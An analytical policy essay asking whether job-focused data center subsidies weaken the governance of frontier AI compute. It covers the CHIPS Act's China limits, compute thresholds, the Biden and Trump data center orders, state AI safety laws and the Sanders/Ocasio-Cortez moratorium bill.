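The CHIPS Act limits how much companies that receive its subsidies can expand chip production in China. For ten years after an award, a recipient generally can't expand its capacity to make advanced chips at a site in China by 5 percent or more. The limit for existing factories that make older chips is 10 percent, and a company can build a new factory for older chips only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products for the local market. If a company breaks these terms, the Commerce Department can recover the entire award. Similar limits apply to the investment tax credit.

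The limit mattered most to foreign companies with large fabs in China. Samsung, for example, makes memory chips in Xi'an and had to weigh the subsidy for its Texas fabs against its freedom to expand in Xi'an. The Commerce Department justified the terms on security grounds when it completed them in 2023. They also address the political objection that a company might take American money and hire people in China, but they don't require the company to hire anyone in the United States.

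## Whether the jobs argument distorts the governance of frontier compute

The CHIPS Act's limits on expansion in China show that a government can attach terms to a subsidy that are unrelated to employment. Some researchers want governments to attach similar terms to frontier compute, the large clusters of chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. The jobs argument could hinder this if officials bargain over 50 jobs and never ask what the company will do with its chips. State subsidy deals do leave that question out, but there is much less evidence that job promises are the reason.

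### Why chips and buildings are a place to start

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the early case for governing AI through computing power. A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to make an AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of electricity, so a government can find the building. Officials can count the chips and calculate how much computing they do. They can stop a buyer from getting chips, or have a cloud company shut off a customer. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so officials have few suppliers to watch.

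Researchers call this approach compute governance. Some proposals are fairly ordinary, such as making cloud companies identify their customers and report very large computing jobs. Others, such as chips that a regulator could disable remotely, are much further from use. A building's location is also a poor guide to the work inside, because most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies and most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware.

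Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, both cover models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such a threshold only to identify models for notification and further testing, and combining it with other measures as the technology changes.

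Compute thresholds have already started to miss some frontier models. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives another reason. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of the total compute. Developers now rely much more on later stages and on data generated by other models, and the rules often don't count the compute used for either.

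Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold at that level may not help for long. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and fall below the lower threshold after about 15 months.

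Data centers still matter, because Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. By a rough calculation, a 20-megawatt building could power about 15,000 H200 chips, using the ratio of power to chips for those stored in Hong Kong. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. A regulator who watched only the giant campuses could miss a frontier training run, but a giant campus is still good evidence of who can run hundreds of experiments at once.

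### Four claims to test

The idea that the jobs argument distorts compute governance combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy terms ask for jobs and investment instead of security, reporting or public access | Officials trade away other terms to get jobs | Officials ask for both, or drop the job terms and still ask for nothing else |
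| Projects create local and union interests that oppose later limits | These groups help defeat AI oversight, citing jobs | They stay out of such fights or support the rules |
| Companies or officials use the threat of lost investment against AI safety laws | Politicians block or weaken a law because of the threat | Laws pass anyway, or fail for other reasons |
| Confidentiality agreements hide who is building what | Regulators can't identify large clusters because of them | Regulators have other ways to find out |

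### What subsidy terms ask for

The exemptions in Texas, Washington, Georgia and Virginia depend on investment, jobs and pay. None of them requires a company to protect its AI models from theft, report large training runs or share computing power with universities. The reason for this omission is conjecture. Texas created its exemption in 2013, when data centers mostly held websites and company files, so its legislators had no reason to think about model security, let alone trade it away for jobs.

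Two federal orders issued six months apart provide a better test, because they set very different terms for the same kind of project. President Biden's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025) offered companies federal land for frontier data centers. President Trump replaced it in July with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025).

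| | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Winners of a competition for federal sites | Projects with $500 million committed or over 100 MW of new demand, and others that agencies select |
| Security of AI models | Companies must follow federal standards | No specific terms |
| Testing of AI models | Companies must agree to evaluations with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Companies must report them, and officials can exclude some | None |
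| Public access | Companies must plan to sell spare computing to startups | None |
| Labor | Officials consider wages, apprenticeships and union agreements | None |
| Electricity | Companies must pay for new clean power | None |

The Biden and Trump orders are evidence against the claim that job goals crowd out oversight, at least in the federal government. Biden's order had both labor and security terms, and it even told officials to favor sites near communities that wanted the jobs. Trump's order had neither kind of term, although agencies can still add terms to individual leases. If job goals crowded out oversight, the order with labor terms should have had weaker security terms. The two administrations' different views of regulation are a simpler explanation for the difference between the orders.

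Officials were supposed to choose the winning companies under Biden's order by June 30, 2025, and Trump revoked the order on July 23. So nobody knows whether companies would have accepted its testing and security requirements in return for land and faster permits.

### Local allies

The best evidence that data centers create a constituency against regulation comes from Washington State. In 2026 legislators considered House Bill 2515, which would have made data centers disclose their energy and water use, forecast their power needs and meet clean power requirements. Tech companies, labor unions and towns that benefit from data centers testified against it, citing jobs and property tax revenue, according to GeekWire (2026). The bill failed after Microsoft publicly opposed it.

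This is a documented case of unions and local governments helping to stop a reporting rule. It doesn't show that the jobs argument decided the outcome, since Microsoft and Amazon also lobbied hard for changes. In the same session, legislators who were short of money ended the tax break for refurbishing existing data centers, a change that should raise $143.9 million in 2027–29. The Data Center Coalition warned that this would also lead to job losses, but the legislators evidently weren't persuaded.

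The idea that the same groups would fight AI safety rules is conjecture. House Bill 2515 was about electricity and water. A rule requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities doesn't take work away from an electrician in Quincy, so a union there has little reason to oppose it. Promised jobs did help defeat a ban on construction in Maine, but that ban would have taken work away.

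Limits on AI training might not eliminate many local jobs either, though this case is less obvious. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by changing what companies use their chips for. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66 percent of a developer's compute to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. The chips would keep running, so data centers would still need their technicians and guards. Construction workers could lose work if developers then ordered fewer new buildings.

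### Threats to take investment elsewhere

Companies have used the threat of losing jobs to oppose AI regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that defined frontier models with a compute threshold, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. OpenAI wrote to its sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his veto message mainly criticized it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law.

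New York's RAISE Act met similar opposition. Leading the Future, a political committee with donors from the AI industry, said the act would harm America's lead in AI jobs and innovation and campaigned against the sponsor, Alex Bores. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The lobbying may well have weakened both states' laws, but it didn't prevent them.

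Threatening to build elsewhere should be less effective against an AI safety law than against a tax, because safety laws apply to the developer wherever it keeps its servers. A company that puts its next data center in Nevada would still have to comply with California's law unless it stopped doing business in California. The jobs that opponents of these laws mention are also mostly those of engineers and startup founders, not permanent data center jobs.

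In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, used the argument about startups against a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because its threshold was 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's statement and attacks the draft for reasons other than Sacks's.

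Sacks has a point about the threshold. As algorithms improve, legislators have to keep lowering it to cover models with the same abilities, and each cut brings in smaller companies. At the chip speed assumed above, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million to $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour, which a well-funded startup could afford. But legislators can protect startups without leaving the threshold high, as California does by reserving SB 53's heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

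The federal government has also used broadband subsidies to discourage states from regulating AI. In 2025 some senators tried to make states choose between regulating AI and receiving certain broadband funds, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. That December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws the department considered onerous. But the order's stated purpose was American security, economic strength and dominance in AI, and the money was unrelated to data center jobs.

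Proposals to regulate AI have continued. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. In Congress, the updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor for AI legislation.

### Secrecy about who is building

Residents of El Paso had good reason to complain about secrecy, since Meta's local tax deal was in the name of Wurldwide, LLC. A Good Jobs First report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, found that information is also lacking more widely about which companies receive data center subsidies and where.

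These nondisclosure agreements are much less likely to hide frontier compute from a national regulator. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is visible from space, and its developer has to ask a utility for power. Biden's 2023 order on AI also required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters, but federal officials lost that source of information when Trump revoked the order.

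Confidentiality could still weaken the terms of a subsidy, because a city council that doesn't know whether its applicant is Meta or a bank can't tell whether to ask about AI models. This is plausible, but there is no documented case of a council that would have asked.

Some secrecy is also reasonable. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's records of who has how much compute and what they use it for would be an attractive target for foreign spies and competitors. A government could publish each company's name and the size of its subsidy but keep the details of its chips and training runs confidential.

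### Rivalry with China explains more

Biden and Trump disagreed about nearly every condition for federal support of data centers, but their orders gave similar reasons for building them. *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025) said Biden's order would maintain America's competitive advantage and protect its national security. Trump's order also cited security and prosperity. Biden's order mentioned new jobs as one benefit among many.

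Trump's main order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), follows the same pattern. It set up a voluntary program in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability rather than a compute threshold. The order rules out using the program as a basis for mandatory licensing. Its stated reasons are cybersecurity, competition with adversaries and a refusal to burden the industry.

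The debate over slowing AI development is also mostly about rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Their disagreement does not depend on how many jobs data centers create.

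These documents contain only the reasons that officials and executives chose to give, and a politician can care about both China and opening a new plant. But at the federal level, it is hard to see what the jobs argument explains that security and competition don't. It explains more in the states. Georgia, for example, doesn't conduct foreign policy, and its exemption lists high-quality jobs among its purposes.

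The jobs argument may even have led to more limits on data centers. When a company promises thousands of jobs and a town gets 50, opponents can easily use the shortfall to argue against the next project. Brookings counts more than 100 communities with moratoria, and more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. High electricity bills, noise and water use probably account for most of this opposition, so how much disappointing job numbers contributed is a guess. These moratoria also do little to govern AI, because a company can train the same model in another county.

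### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect local opposition with AI safety. On March 25, 2026, they announced a bill that would halt data center construction nationwide. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

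The Senate text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any center that develops or runs AI at scale. It also covers centers above 20 megawatts with the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Companies couldn't build new ones or upgrade old ones until Congress passed laws that did all of the following:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products as safe before their release.
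- Workers would share in the gains from AI, and policies would prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers couldn't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and nearby communities could reject them.
- New data centers would get no government subsidies and would have to create union jobs.

The moratorium would last until Congress explicitly ended it. Meanwhile, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each data center, including its temporary and permanent jobs, its energy use and the companies that finance it. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. No state does anything comparable to check its own job promises.

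The bill uses employment mainly as an argument against AI. Its findings begin with warnings from ten prominent people, and six of those warnings are about machines replacing workers. One is Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If that is even partly right, a data center's 50 or 500 permanent jobs are a trivial part of its effect on employment.

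TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), a summary from a technology talk show, argues that the bill's conditions are unachievable without international coordination. It notes that the bill quotes AI executives who would support a pause if other countries joined, but doesn't require anyone to negotiate a joint pause. This criticism is fair, because a ban with no end date would stop American companies from building data centers while Chinese companies continued.

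The digest also predicts that investment would move to allies such as Canada and Australia. This prediction is less convincing, because the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Canada could welcome the investment but would have trouble getting American chips. The export ban would do less to slow China, which already makes its own chips.

Another weakness of a construction ban as a way to govern frontier AI is that companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have. If algorithms really become six times more efficient each year, companies could train much better models there without adding servers. The ban would slow research that needs more chips, but only the requirement for federal approval would address what the models can do.

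WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* also describes its passage as unlikely, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium.

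### Attaching other terms to incentives

A milder option is for governments to ask for something other than jobs in return for data center subsidies. Biden's 2025 order is the most complete model, with terms on security, testing and access to spare computing. A state could put similar terms in its sales tax exemption. This would give it influence over companies that it can't easily regulate in other ways, which is an argument for keeping some subsidies.

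Attaching security conditions to a subsidy works only if the subsidy is worth more to the company than the conditions cost. Suppose a company plans a $10 billion campus and a state offers a tax break worth 2 percent of that, or $200 million, if the company improves its security. If the improvements cost $50 million, the company should accept. If they cost $300 million, it will turn down the tax break and build anyway. The state will have saved $200 million but learned nothing about the company's models.

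Competition between states weakens this leverage further. If a second state has an equally good site and offers $200 million with no terms, the company saves $50 million by going there. A state that can supply electricity a year sooner could probably still insist on its terms. Most other states would have to agree on common terms or leave the terms to the federal government, which can apply the same ones everywhere.

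States also lack the expertise to judge whether a developer has protected its models from Chinese hackers. The Texas comptroller's office already has a backlog of simpler audits, which mostly involve counting jobs, floor space and investment.

Outside auditors could do some of the work. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would log every computing job their chips run, and auditors would check the logs before the companies published how they divided their compute. They estimate that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Their plan isn't tied to subsidies, but a state could require this disclosure as a condition of its exemption. Anthropic already publishes some figures voluntarily and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier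 labs*. A state could also require companies to join the federal government's voluntary testing program, which would leave the technical judgment to federal experts.

Any such terms would have to bind the company that controls the servers, which may not own the data center. At Meta's Hyperion campus, a venture controlled by Blue Owl owns the data center and Meta rents it. In a colocation center, the owner may not know what its tenants are computing. Biden's order dealt with this by covering companies that build, own or operate a center. A state could apply its terms to the company that claims the exemption on the servers, since it usually controls them.

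Federal policy leaves states some room to attach security conditions to tax exemptions. Trump's December 2025 order told officials to draft a law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on AI compute and data center infrastructure. A security condition might fit that exception, though a company could argue that it is really a rule about AI models.

Security and reporting terms might be easier to enforce than job promises. Owners replace their servers every few years and claim the exemption again each time. If a company broke those terms, the state could deny the exemption on the next purchase instead of trying to recover tax it had already given up.
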